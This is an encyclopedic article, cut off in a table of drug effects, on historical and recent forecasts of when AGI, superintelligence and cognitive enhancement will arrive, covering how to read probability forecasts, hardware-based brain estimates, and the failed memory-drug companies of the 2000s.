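# Forecasts of when superintelligence and human cognitive enhancement will arrive

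## What is being forecast and how to read a forecast

A superintelligence is a mind much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. None exists yet, but people have been predicting since the 1960s when one will arrive. Related forecasts concern cognitive enhancement, which means raising a healthy person's mental abilities above what they would otherwise be. Enhancement ranges from a pill that sharpens attention for an afternoon to changes that would make people far more intelligent than anyone now alive, and only the far end of that range would count as superintelligence.

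Forecasters have considered several routes to superhuman intelligence. Vinge (1993), in *The coming technological Singularity*, listed four: superhumanly intelligent computers, large computer networks that "wake up" along with their users, connections between people and computers so close that the user becomes superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. The devices for connecting people to computers are now called brain-computer interfaces, and they work by recording from the brain or stimulating it. Biological improvement could come from drugs, which act on an existing brain, or from genetics, with parents and doctors choosing between embryos or editing their DNA. Whole brain emulation, which is not on Vinge's list, would mean scanning a particular brain and running a detailed simulation of it on a computer.

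Some of these routes would take much longer than others to have an effect after they first succeed. A working drug could help an adult within hours, while a child born in 2030 from an edited embryo would turn 25 in 2055. A date for "genetic enhancement" can therefore mean the first birth or, decades later, the first enhanced adults at work.

### Milestones on the machine route

Many AI forecasts are about something short of superintelligence, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do almost any intellectual task a human can. Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), and Shane Legg, later a founder of DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. AGI has never had a single agreed test. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes several that forecasters use. Some require systems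 that do most economically valuable work at human level, some require systems that carry out most professions as well as a typical person, and some are based on a measurable effect on the whole economy rather than on tasks.

The choice of milestone can move the forecast date by decades. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, and 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations. People can also disagree about whether AGI is already here. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman spoke of "the AGI era". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man named a definition or a test. When a reporter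 asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took his answer as proof that the term had become marketing.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, has largely replaced the term in its own forecasts with a sequence of narrower milestones. These milestones recur in most of the recent debate.

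| Milestone | Meaning | Test in the group's model |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Using 5% of the company's computing power, it gets as much coding done as the human staff would without AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI | Using 1% of the computing power, it judges research as well as a staff made up entirely of people as good as the best one |
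| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it can automate 95% of US remote-work jobs |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | Much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | It does those jobs so well that its lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional |

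The step from AC to SAR exists because writing code is only part of AI research. The rest is choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results, which the group calls research taste.

Each forecast date applies to a particular milestone. According to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), in April 2026 Kokotajlo gave even odds that an Automated Coder would exist by mid-2028. His matching date for TED-AI was about July 2029, as a reader took it from the chart. The time from there to superintelligence is even less certain. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year and a 60% chance that it would follow within three. When the host of AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, asked Lifland why the group had expected superhuman AI in 2027, Lifland first asked which kind. At the time of the first draft, Kokotajlo's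 even-odds date had been 2027 for AGI but perhaps 2030 for superintelligence.

### Standard deviations, IQ and what counts as an improvement

The group measures "twice the lead" in standard deviations (SDs), the usual measure of spread in a population. Makers of IQ tests, for example, rank people against others of their age and convert the ranks to a scale with an average of 100 and an SD of 15. About two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. A score of 130 is two SDs above average and higher than about 98% of people's scores, and roughly one person in 740 scores above 145.

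Because IQ scores are based on ranks, equal differences in score do not mean equal differences in intelligence, and a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 70. A gain of five points would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. Small shifts across a whole population can have large effects at the extremes. If everyone gained five points, the share of people above the old 145 mark would nearly triple.

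The AI Futures Project places an AI on such a scale by asking what share of people it would outperform, and it imagines many parallel Earths to supply enough people for the top of the scale. Suppose the best researcher at an AI company is 3 SDs above the median one. An AI that leads the best researcher by twice that gap is at 9 SDs, a level that about one person in a billion Earths would reach. The definition of superintelligence applies the same rule to all professions. Its "median professional" is the person who would be in the middle if everyone who takes the SAT, the American college entrance test, had trained for the job. Nobody can check a figure like 9 SDs against real people, so the definition is more a concept than a measurement.

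Forecasts of human enhancement have a different difficulty, because at least three things can pass for an improvement:

- *A higher test score.* People who practise one kind of puzzle get better at that puzzle, and their score goes up whether or not anything else does.
- *Better performance on the day.* Coffee after a bad night restores attention for some hours. The drinker works better that morning and has the same abilities the next week.
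- *Higher general ability.* People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, and psychologists explain the pattern by a general ability behind them all. Raising it should bring lasting gains on many tasks that the person never practised.

A trial that gives volunteers a pill and tests their memory two hours later can show only that the pill improved their performance that day. To show a broader or lasting improvement, researchers would need several tests that the volunteers hadn't practised, and a follow-up. A single benchmark is a similarly limited measure of AI, because a model can do well on it and badly elsewhere. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) tries to address this by comparing models with a well-educated adult, using tests adapted from human test batteries in ten areas, such as reasoning, memory and perception. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%,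 with strong results in knowledge and very weak ones in storing long-term memories.

### One forecast, several dates

A careful forecast spreads probability over many years. Here is an invented example for an AI milestone, dated the end of 2026.

| Year | Chance that it arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | 3% |
| 2028 | 7% | 10% |
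| 2029 | 9% | 19% |
| 2030 | 10% | 29% |
| 2031 | 8% | 37% |
| 2032 | 7% | 44% |
| 2033 | 6% | 50% |
| 2034 to 2060 | 40%, thinning out over time | 90% |
| Later or never | 10% | |

The 10% date is the end of 2028, the 50% date (the median) is the end of 2033, and the 90% date is the end of 2060. The most likely single year, or mode, is 2030, although this forecaster thinks there is a 71% chance that the event happens after 2030 or never. These are all accurate summaries of the same forecast, so a newspaper could report in January that the machine "could be here by 2028" and in June that the same expert "now expects 2033". Readers would think the forecast had moved back five years, even though it hadn't changed.

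The median falls after the mode because the forecast has a long late tail. Real forecasts have a similar shape. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The 10% date is five years before the median, while the 90% date is more than fifty years after it. Part of the reason, according to the AI Futures Project, is that growth in computing power and research staff will slow over time, which spreads the remaining probability thinly over many years.

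### Where the dates come from

The simplest way to make a forecast is to extrapolate a trend. The forecaster finds a quantity that has grown steadily, picks a level that would mean success and extends the line to that level. In late 2025 the AI Futures Project put the leading AI companies' revenue at about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. Six more years of that growth would bring revenue to roughly $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group gives this extrapolation some weight but admits that every earlier fast-growing technology industry levelled off. It has more trust in the trend in time horizon. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled human needs for the task.

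Surveys collect the views of many researchers, most of whom have not thought hard about the question. In the 2023 survey, the answers differed a good deal depending on whether the organisers asked for the probability by a given year or the year for a given probability.

On prediction sites such as Metaculus and Manifold, anyone can post or bet on a probability and revise it as news comes in. In December 2025, a combined forecast from the two sites was a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. But each question has detailed criteria for when it has come true, and these may describe an easier milestone than the forecaster had in mind. For example, in 2018 Kokotajlo answered a Metaculus question on "human-machine intelligence parity" and took it to mean something like TED-AI. Lifland has since noted that the question may resolve before TED-AI arrives.

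Explicit models are sets of equations for the things that drive progress, such as computing power, staff and the speed-up from AI itself. The modeller gives each input a range, a computer runs the equations thousands of times with values drawn from those ranges, and the results form a distribution. Many of the ranges are guesses, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges of its own, but readers can see them and try others.

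Readers can also confuse the median date from all of a model's runs with the date from a single run that sets every input to its middle value. The two can be far apart. For example, a project might have three stages, each with a 60% chance of taking two years and a 40% chance of taking twenty. The middle value for each stage is two years, so the single run gives six years. But the chance that all three stages go quickly is only about 22%, and the median for the whole project is 24 years.

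### The press reports of January 2026

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI automates its own research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent. Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027 when the writing began and 2028 by publication. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on co-author Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, says the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and "because it would be annoying to change". Other members of the team had later medians. The post suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning it moves faster than about four in five of the futures the team could imagine.

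The AI Futures Project released its new model in December 2025, with later dates, and several newspapers reported that the group had pushed back its 2027 prediction of the end of the world. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which the group published in response in January 2026, names articles in *The Guardian*, *The Independent*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror*, and also faults *The Washington Post*. It identifies three errors in the coverage. Some reporters implied that the group had been confident about 2027. Some compared the old most likely year with a new median, or with a single run of the new model at middle values. Others credited Kokotajlo with the date on the model's website, which at the time used Lifland's inputs.

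Comparing a median with a most likely year can exaggerate how far a forecast has moved. Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from 2028 to December 2030, a slip of about two and a half years if 2028 means the middle of that year. Measured from 2027, the most likely year, the slip looks like three and a half years. Lifland's median was January 2035, and comparing that with 2027 would suggest a delay of seven or eight years. The papers were right that the forecasts had moved later, but wrong about how far and about how sure the forecasters had been.

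The forecasters are partly to blame, because they put a year in their title and, as they conceded, did not report their old medians or new most likely year very prominently. They changed the website to show Kokotajlo's inputs. In the comments on *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo or a colleague says that they also wrote to each publication, and that one replied and denied any mistake.

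### Forecasts with an "if"

Some forecasts hold only under a stated condition. Sentinel, a forecasting team, estimated in 2026 that superintelligence would arrive between 2028 and 2050, with 2039 as the middle of its members' medians, assuming that no government or company deliberately slows progress and no catastrophe intervenes. The estimate doesn't include how likely that condition is, so a reader who wants an unconditional forecast has to account for it. Suppose the invented table above assumes no slowdown, so that its 50% chance by the end of 2033 applies only in that case. If a slowdown is 40% likely and would cut the chance to 20%, the overall chance is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20%, or 38%. The median then moves past 2033, even though nobody has changed their view of the technology.

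Forecasters do not always know whether their own dates allow for slowdowns. In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project admitted that its supporting documents had implied that its forecasts did, while some of its members were assuming there would be no slowdowns. Since then it has given dates for a world that goes "as fast as is technically feasible".

By the end of 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had proposed that AI companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that starting this rule in January 2027 would delay a Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months and TED-AI by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model from Lifland's group and found that a 60-day wait would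 delay superintelligence by about four months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted would delay it by 37 days.

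## The first dated forecasts, 1965 to 2005

Most later forecasts of superintelligence rest on an argument by the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine, he concluded, would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

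This argument concerns what happens once the first such machine exists, whenever that is. Good separately judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century.

### Dates by guesswork

Good made several forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced early AI predictions back to their original texts, found that in 1959 Good allowed 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, for a "really useful artificial brain", which gives a range of 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and by 1970 his guess was 1994, give or take ten years. The expected wait had therefore grown from 16 years to 24.

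The 1962 guess included a price of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) based the price on the number of neurons in the human cortex, about ten billion. Good thought it more likely than not that machine intelligence had no ceiling. If it did have one, computers would still translate languages and write uninspired poetry, but the main hope of explosive progress would lie with "specially bred men and women". Good gave no date for this breeding.

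Others did date human enhancement. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes an exercise at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which 82 experts answered rounds of questionnaires and saw summaries of one another's answers between rounds. Two of the panels considered a direct link between a brain and a computer that would extend a person's intelligence. The median date was 2020 on the science panel and 2010 on the automation panel, and the middle half of the science panel's answers ran from 1990 to "never". The science panel also considered drugs that raise intelligence, excluding those that only sharpen the mind for a while. The report lists items in order of median date, which places these drugs between 2000 and 2020. The study also forecast a machine that could score above 150 on standard IQ tests by about 2000.

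Only some early AI researchers earned their reputation for wild optimism. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, but 42% expected them to take more than 50. In the most notorious forecast of the period, *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in 1970 as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it, and Muehlhauser found enough plain errors in the article to doubt the quotation.

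### Measuring the brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec used a calculation instead of a guess. In the early 1970s he was trying to make a computer see in three dimensions, and found it far too slow even for that. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were fast enough and the field lacked ideas. Moravec thought AI needed more computing power, and tried to calculate how much more.

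Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, started his calculation with the retina, the best understood large circuit in the human nervous system. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each signals edges or movement in its own patch of the image about ten times a second, which makes ten million detections a second. A robot vision program needs around 100 instructions for one detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 100 trillion (10^14) instructions a second.

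An earlier version of this estimate scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by volume, and came out ten times lower. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) put the brain at ten trillion operations a second. An average supercomputer of the time performed a billion, so matching the brain required a ten-thousandfold improvement. Computing had improved a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century. At that rate, a ten-thousandfold (10^4) improvement would take 4/3 as long as a thousandfold (10^3) one, or about 27 years from 1993, which gives 2020.

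Moravec was more cautious about robots, and forecast that those with human-class reasoning would arrive between 2030 and 2040. A robot has to carry its computer, and in his scheme onboard computers were years behind supercomputers.

On Moravec's 1993 trend, every extra factor of ten in the brain estimate adds nearly seven years to the forecast, and the estimates differ by far more than a factor of ten. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counted signals instead of scaling up the retina. His *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) multiplied 100 billion neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, and got roughly 10^17. The table applies this trend to five estimates.

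| Operations per second | Basis of the estimate | Date on the 1993 trend |
|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | Moravec in 1974, from switching events in the brain | 2013 |
| 10^13 | Moravec, from the retina, scaled by number of neurons | 2020 |
| 10^14 | Moravec, from the retina, scaled by volume | 2026 |
| 10^17 | Bostrom, from signals at every synapse | 2046 |
| 2 × 10^19 | Bostrom in 2005, for simulating each neuron in biological detail | 2062 |

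The weak step in the retina method is extrapolating to the rest of the brain, which assumes that all neural tissue does about as much useful computing for its size. Bostrom argued that the low figure might still be fair, because edge detection is a simple and ancient job that evolution has had plenty of time to streamline, so the cortex is, if anything, likely to be less efficient than the retina. But some participants at a 1992 workshop on thinking machines suspected that single neurons do far more than people generally believed. If so, the largest computers of the day could have been ten billion times too weak.

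Moravec's own dates slipped too, mainly because between 1974 and the late 1990s he raised his estimate of the brain's computing power a hundredfold and came to assume a much smaller budget. The trend line had little to do with the delay. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that in 1974 he planned to connect a million cheap chips in a project on the scale of Apollo, which would take about ten years. When no such project appeared, he hoped for a supercomputer of the kind the weapons laboratories bought, in about 20 years. By the mid-1980s he was waiting for a $10,000 machine in 2020 or 2030, and by the late 1990s for a $1,000 one by about 2030.

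### From fast computers to superintelligence

Predicting when superintelligence will arrive from the date of brain-sized hardware requires further assumptions about software. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made fairly loose ones. In *Technological Singularity*, a version of the essay that lists the four routes, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be "surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030". He gave explicit years because a friendly critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising results in thirty years. He based the range on the hardware trend, which three of the four routes depend on, and gave no separate date for the fourth, biological improvement. He also expected many false starts in software, so that thinking machines would arrive only when hardware was well beyond the brain's power.

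Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably a much easier route to superintelligence than building AI. He argued that the hardest development problems are already solved in people, and that adding to a working mind ought to be easier than understanding one well enough to build it from nothing. He counted ordinary tools as amplification, and thought a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. Implants seemed much harder to him. A link carrying 100 bits a second would help stroke patients, but adding a fast new channel to a healthy adult brain seemed so difficult that he suggested starting with animal embryos, whose brains could grow around the electrodes.

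The argument shows why the first steps in amplification are easy. It is less convincing about the later ones, because the human half of the partnership stays the same while the computer improves. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) later made a similar point about people joined by networks, noting that the human side is limited to a few billion people, while the machine side has "a lot more headroom".

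Bostrom dated the hardware and the software separately. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 trillion operations a second. If speed doubled every 12 to 18 months, the best machines would reach the low estimate of the brain's processing power between 2004 and 2008 and the high one between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years longer to get access. The software would come from copying the brain's learning rules and its wiring at birth. Bostrom offered "a wild guess" that the necessary neuroscience would take fifteen years, until 2012. He expected superintelligence to follow human-level AI fairly soon, because faster chips would speed up the AI and one machine could copy skills directly from another.

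Bostrom later added dated postscripts to the paper. In those of 1998 and 2000, he reported that hardware was on schedule or slightly ahead. By October 2005, IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 260 trillion operations a second, more than Moravec's figure for the brain, but Bostrom saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In the postscript of March 2008, he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%. This seemed less confident than the abstract, where he had promised "the case for believing" in superhuman AI within the first third of the century. Bostrom called it a clarification, saying that a case for something does not rule out a case against it. He gave no overall probability in the original paper, so readers can't tell from it whether his view had changed, or by how much.

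The American inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the best-known dates and has changed them least. In 1999 he proposed a "law of accelerating returns", which extends the steady growth in computing to technology in general. He argued that whenever one technology reaches its limits, inventors find another that continues the trend. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* dated human-level AI to 2029 and the Singularity, when people merge with their machines, to 2045. He repeated both dates in a 2024 sequel. The merger depends on linking brains to computers, which Kurzweil expects to begin in the 2030s with microscopic robots inside the brain. His 2045 forecast therefore combines AI and human amplification, which Vinge treated as separate routes to superintelligence.

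### What the hardware calculation left out

The hardware forecasts held up well, and when they were wrong, they mostly predicted progress that was too slow. Several supercomputers passed ten trillion operations a second in the early 2000s, long before 2020, and in 2004 Virginia Tech reached that speed with 1,100 Apple computers for about $6 million. Between Bostrom's starting point in 1997 and Blue Gene/L in 2005, the speed of the top machine doubled about every 13 months, almost twice as fast as on Moravec's trend. In 2022 the American supercomputer Frontier passed 10^18 operations a second, which exceeds every estimate in the table except the last.

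But Blue Gene/L did not think, because nobody had software that could think. When a critic accused Bostrom of equating intelligence with calculating speed, he replied in *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously* that processing power was only an estimate of the hardware needed to replicate human cognition. That is a fair defence, but it means the method can be used to estimate roughly when hardware will stop being the obstacle, whereas people wanted to know when an intelligent machine would arrive.

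The brain estimates cover the computing power needed to run an adult mind, but not to train one. A person's brain takes about twenty years to learn what an adult knows, and a computer that only just matched it, and learned no more efficiently, would take as long. To finish in three months, the computer would have to be 80 times faster, and on Moravec's trend that speed would arrive about 13 years later. Later models based on computing power therefore start from the total computation needed for training.

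Bostrom also misjudged backpropagation, a method that trains a neural network by tracing its errors back through the connections. He thought it scaled badly beyond a few thousand neurons and looked to neuroscience for something better. Engineers later scaled it up and used it to train today's leading models. Good had been closer in 1965, when he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry".

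Bostrom thought that cameras, microphones and robot limbs would easily provide enough data. The most important data turned out to be the enormous amount of text that people had written for one another. This may explain why abilities arrived in a different order from the one Moravec expected. He forecast robots that could clean a house between 2000 and 2010, and machines that reasoned like people some thirty years later. By 2026 machines reason and write very well, but most people still clean their homes without such robots.

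The forecasts also left out how much buyers would spend on computers, which is needed to get a date from falling prices. AI researchers' computers stayed at about a million instructions a second for decades because their budgets fell as fast as prices did.

A weaker version of the method holds up better. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) argued that AI tends to improve as quickly as researchers get faster machines. Both the long stagnation on slow computers and the progress since fit that claim.

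### The early dates seen from December 2026

All of Good's dates have passed, including the end of his last range, 2004. Both of the RAND panels' median dates for linking brains to computers have also passed, and the implants that exist are for treating patients. The forecasts made between 1993 and 2005 could still prove right. Vinge's range, which he still stood by in 2010, has four years left. Kurzweil forecast human-level AI for 2029, and in April 2026 Kokotajlo gave the same year for an AI that matches top experts at virtually everything. Sentinel's middle estimate for superintelligence, 2039, falls between Vinge's limit and Kurzweil's 2045.

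These forecasters deserve less credit than they may seem to. The same trend could have produced almost any date from 2013 to 2062, depending on the estimate used for the brain, and the dates that now look reasonable came with a largely mistaken account of how the software would be written. The forecasts also weren't independent. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in a well-known collection came from just three groups, one of them a tight-knit circle of futurists that emerged in the 1990s. Vinge cited Moravec's estimate of the wait for brain-sized hardware, and Bostrom took his lower figure for the brain from Moravec's work on the retina, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

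## Forecasts of memory drugs and what the trials found, 2000 to 2025

The 1964 RAND panel's median date for drugs that lastingly raise intelligence fell between 2000 and 2020. As that period began, leading neuroscientists were forecasting something narrower, drugs that improve memory. In June 2000 the magazine *Discover* described a future pill that would let people memorise a Shakespeare play in one reading. The scientists behind the idea, at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, expected human trials to start in two to five years, as Stone (2018) recalls in *Where's That Viagra for Memory?*

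Eric Kandel, a Columbia University neuroscientist who shared the 2000 Nobel Prize in medicine, gave the best-known date. Langreth (2002), in the *Forbes* article *Viagra for the Brain*, quoted him as saying that if progress continued, "we will have drugs for age-related memory loss in five or ten years", or between 2007 and 2012. Kandel's younger rival Timothy Tully, of Cold Spring Harbor, hoped to begin human trials within two years and said success was a matter of "when", not "if". A year later Dennis Choi, head of neuroscience research at the drug company Merck, told *Fortune* that a treatment for memory loss was quite likely in five to ten years, according to *Memory as competitive edge* (Choi and Simons, 2003).

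All three men had a commercial interest in optimistic forecasts. Kandel had founded Memory Pharmaceuticals in 1998, and Tully had co-founded Helicon Therapeutics. In November 2005 BioPharm International repeated Kandel's forecast in the present tense, so a reader would have taken its five to ten years to mean 2010 to 2015.

### From sea slugs to drug targets

Kandel and Tully also had good reason to be confident, because they had worked out much of how a brain cell stores a memory. Brain cells pass signals to one another at junctions called synapses. Intense activity can strengthen a synapse for a long time. Neuroscientists call this long-term potentiation and regard it as a key step in forming a memory. Kandel studied this kind of change in a sea slug, which has only about 20,000 nerve cells, some large enough to see without a microscope.

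In Langreth's account, an incoming signal first sets off a messenger molecule inside the cell, cyclic AMP, which activates proteins that strengthen the synapse for minutes or hours, long enough for a short-term memory. A long-term memory needs new proteins that make the change last. A molecule called CREB starts their production by switching on the necessary genes. Kandel's team found that blocking CREB in slug cells prevented long-term memory but not short-term memory. In 1994 Tully and his colleague Jerry Yin engineered fruit flies with CREB switched on. Normal flies needed ten tries to learn to avoid a scented chamber where they got an electric shock, and the engineered flies needed one.

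Drugs could act at several points in this sequence. Ampakines act at the beginning, by making the AMPA receptors on a brain cell respond more strongly to incoming signals. Rolipram, a failed antidepressant, blocks phosphodiesterase-4, an enzyme that breaks down the messenger cyclic AMP, so the message lasts longer. In 1998 Kandel's team injected old mice with rolipram, and the mice found their way through mazes faster. But doses large enough to improve memory made most human volunteers feel sick. The enzyme has about 20 variants, and Memory Pharmaceuticals looked for a drug that would block only those in the hippocampus, the part of the brain that turns new experiences into memories.

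The animals' tasks were simple, and a change that helps with a simple task may harm performance on a harder one. In *Turbocharging the Brain*, a 2009 Scientific American article, the neurobiologist Alcino Silva described one of his mice, which learned simple things faster than normal but could not learn a complicated puzzle. According to the same article, researchers had by then bred more than 30 kinds of gene-altered mice with better memories, but most of the 200 or so mutations they had tried made memory worse.

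### Patients and healthy buyers

Kandel's date was for age-related memory loss, which lies between illness and normal health. American regulators did not consider it a condition to treat. "Aging isn't a disease", a spokeswoman for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said in the Los Angeles Times' *Researchers Are Keeping Boomers’ Memory Problems in Mind* (2001), and she expected any memory drug to have to help with a major disorder such as Alzheimer's as well. The companies therefore planned to start with patients. Once a drug was approved, doctors could prescribe it to anyone, and the neuroscientist James McGaugh told *Forbes* that the real target was people like "the 44-year-old salesman trying to remember the names of his customers".

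The companies' executives were more cautious about what such a salesman would gain. In a 2004 *USA Today* article that KSL republished, Helicon's chief executive, John Tallman, thought highly functioning people would probably benefit little, even if the drugs helped average people. Randall Carpenter, who ran Sention, said a drug for normal brains would have to be "as safe as water". Choi expected drugs to make a healthy memory sharper than it had ever been, but he gave no date. He also pointed out that memory and intelligence are largely separate, so even a very good memory drug might not make anyone cleverer.

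The forecasts that gave dates were for drugs to treat memory loss in patients, which is easier than improving memory in healthy people. Patients have lost an ability that a drug might restore, and they can reasonably accept side effects that a healthy person would not.

### What happened to the four companies

In 2004 the journal *Science* named four new firms as examples of the trend towards memory drugs: Sention, Cortex Pharmaceuticals, Memory Pharmaceuticals and Helicon.

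Cortex had the most advanced drug, an ampakine called CX516. It failed that February in a trial of 175 patients with mild cognitive impairment, which is memory loss greater than normal for their age. After a delay, patients on CX516 did not remember significantly more of a 15-word list than those on placebo. The quarter with the worst memories did better on the drug, but a result in one subgroup of a failed trial may well be chance. Cortex's chief executive, Roger Stoll, told BioWorld that he would never have put CX516 into trials. The patients got 12 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, while monkeys had shown no significant response below 20 and sleep-deprived men none below 30. This makes the trial a poor test of ampakines in general. Cortex moved on to a stronger ampakine, but by 2009 it was desperately looking for a partner, and Scientific American's *Memories Are Made of This* (2011)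 still counted it among the firms in severe financial trouble.

Scientists from Brown University founded Sention in 1999. According to Citeline's *Memories*, they planned to reduce the safety risk of developing a drug by reusing other companies' shelved or marketed compounds that were thought to be safe in people. Sention raised $13 million and had two compounds in human trials within a few years. In January 2005 it was licensing Merck compounds for Down syndrome and fragile X syndrome, an inherited intellectual disability. By 2009 it had gone out of business.

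Memory Pharmaceuticals tested several drugs in people. In a talk in Auckland reported by Collins, Kandel said, "If you are a mouse, we can handle your age-related memory loss", and added that human trials had begun. In an early safety trial of one of the company's later compounds, MEM 3454, volunteers who took 15 milligrams a day for 13 days improved significantly on a scale of memory for events. But other trials failed, and the company laid off staff. In November 2008 the Swiss company Roche agreed to buy it for 61 cents a share, or about $50 million. Drug Discovery News suggested that Roche mainly wanted to protect its investment in MEM 3454 and a similar compound, which the two companies were developing for Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia.

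Helicon lasted longer because the billionaire Kenneth Dart backed it. By 2009 it had received over $100 million without getting a drug into late-stage trials. Tully used to tell audiences that he had founded Helicon thinking he was making memory enhancers for his parents. By then they were dead, his hair was grey, and he said he was developing the drugs for himself. He had also given up on healthy customers and expected the drugs would probably be "too dangerous for anyone else" but people with debilitating memory problems.

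Dart's other company, Dart NeuroScience, took over the search for new compounds. In December 2017 it told its staff that it would close. It had spent more than $700 million over a decade. According to the statement in the Cayman Compass, the company "has not generated adequate signs of any human memory improvement". Continuing even some of the programmes would have cost several billion dollars more, and management considered the odds of success questionable.

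Dart NeuroScience's failure is stronger evidence against the original forecasts than the other three failures. Cortex tested a weak drug at too low a dose, and a small company can run out of money before it has tested its idea properly. Dart had a patient owner, ten years and Tully himself, and still could not find the effect in people.

Tully's next estimate came in May 2018, after the closure, when he told Stone that FDA approval was realistically another decade away, or about 2028. In 2000 his laboratory had expected the first human trials in two to five years. By 2018 the drug was intended for people recovering from strokes, and its first measure of success would be whether a patient could move an arm again. Kandel's forecast had not come true when its window closed in 2012. In 2013 he was still saying that his treatments worked extremely well in mice and that there was "no reason why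 that wouldn't work in people" (Craig, 2013, *Neuroscientists Discover a Major Cause of Age-Related Memory Loss*).

Some of their colleagues had been more pessimistic. In 2009 Silva thought drugs based on this research might take decades to come into routine use. Rusiko Bourtchouladze, who had contributed to Kandel's prize-winning work, doubted that enhancers for healthy people would arrive in her lifetime.

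### What existing drugs do for healthy, rested adults

Meanwhile, healthy people were taking older drugs to think better. The main ones are methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) and d-amphetamine, which doctors prescribe for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and modafinil, which keeps people with the sleep disorder narcolepsy awake. In 2004 the Cambridge neuropsychologist Barbara Sahakian called modafinil "probably the first smart drug that I've seen", after a study of 60 rested young men in which it improved performance on some tests but not others.

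Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, combined 47 studies of these three drugs. Each compared a single dose, or the first day of a longer course, with placebo in healthy adults who had slept normally. Most tested people 1.5 to 2.5 hours after the dose. To put different tests on one scale, the researchers divided the difference between the average scores on drug and placebo by the standard deviation of the scores. The last column of the table shows where a person of average ability who took the drug would rank among people on placebo.

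| Drug and ability | Average effect (SD) | 95% interval | From the 50th percentile to the |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modafinil, all tests | 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.21 | 55th |
| Modafinil, memory updating | 0.28 | 0.02 to 0.54 | 61st |
| Methylphenidate, all tests | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.32 | 58th |
| Methylphenidate, recall | 0.43 | 0.20 to 0.65 | 67th |
| D-amphetamine, all tests | 0.21 | −0.06 to 0.47 | 58th |

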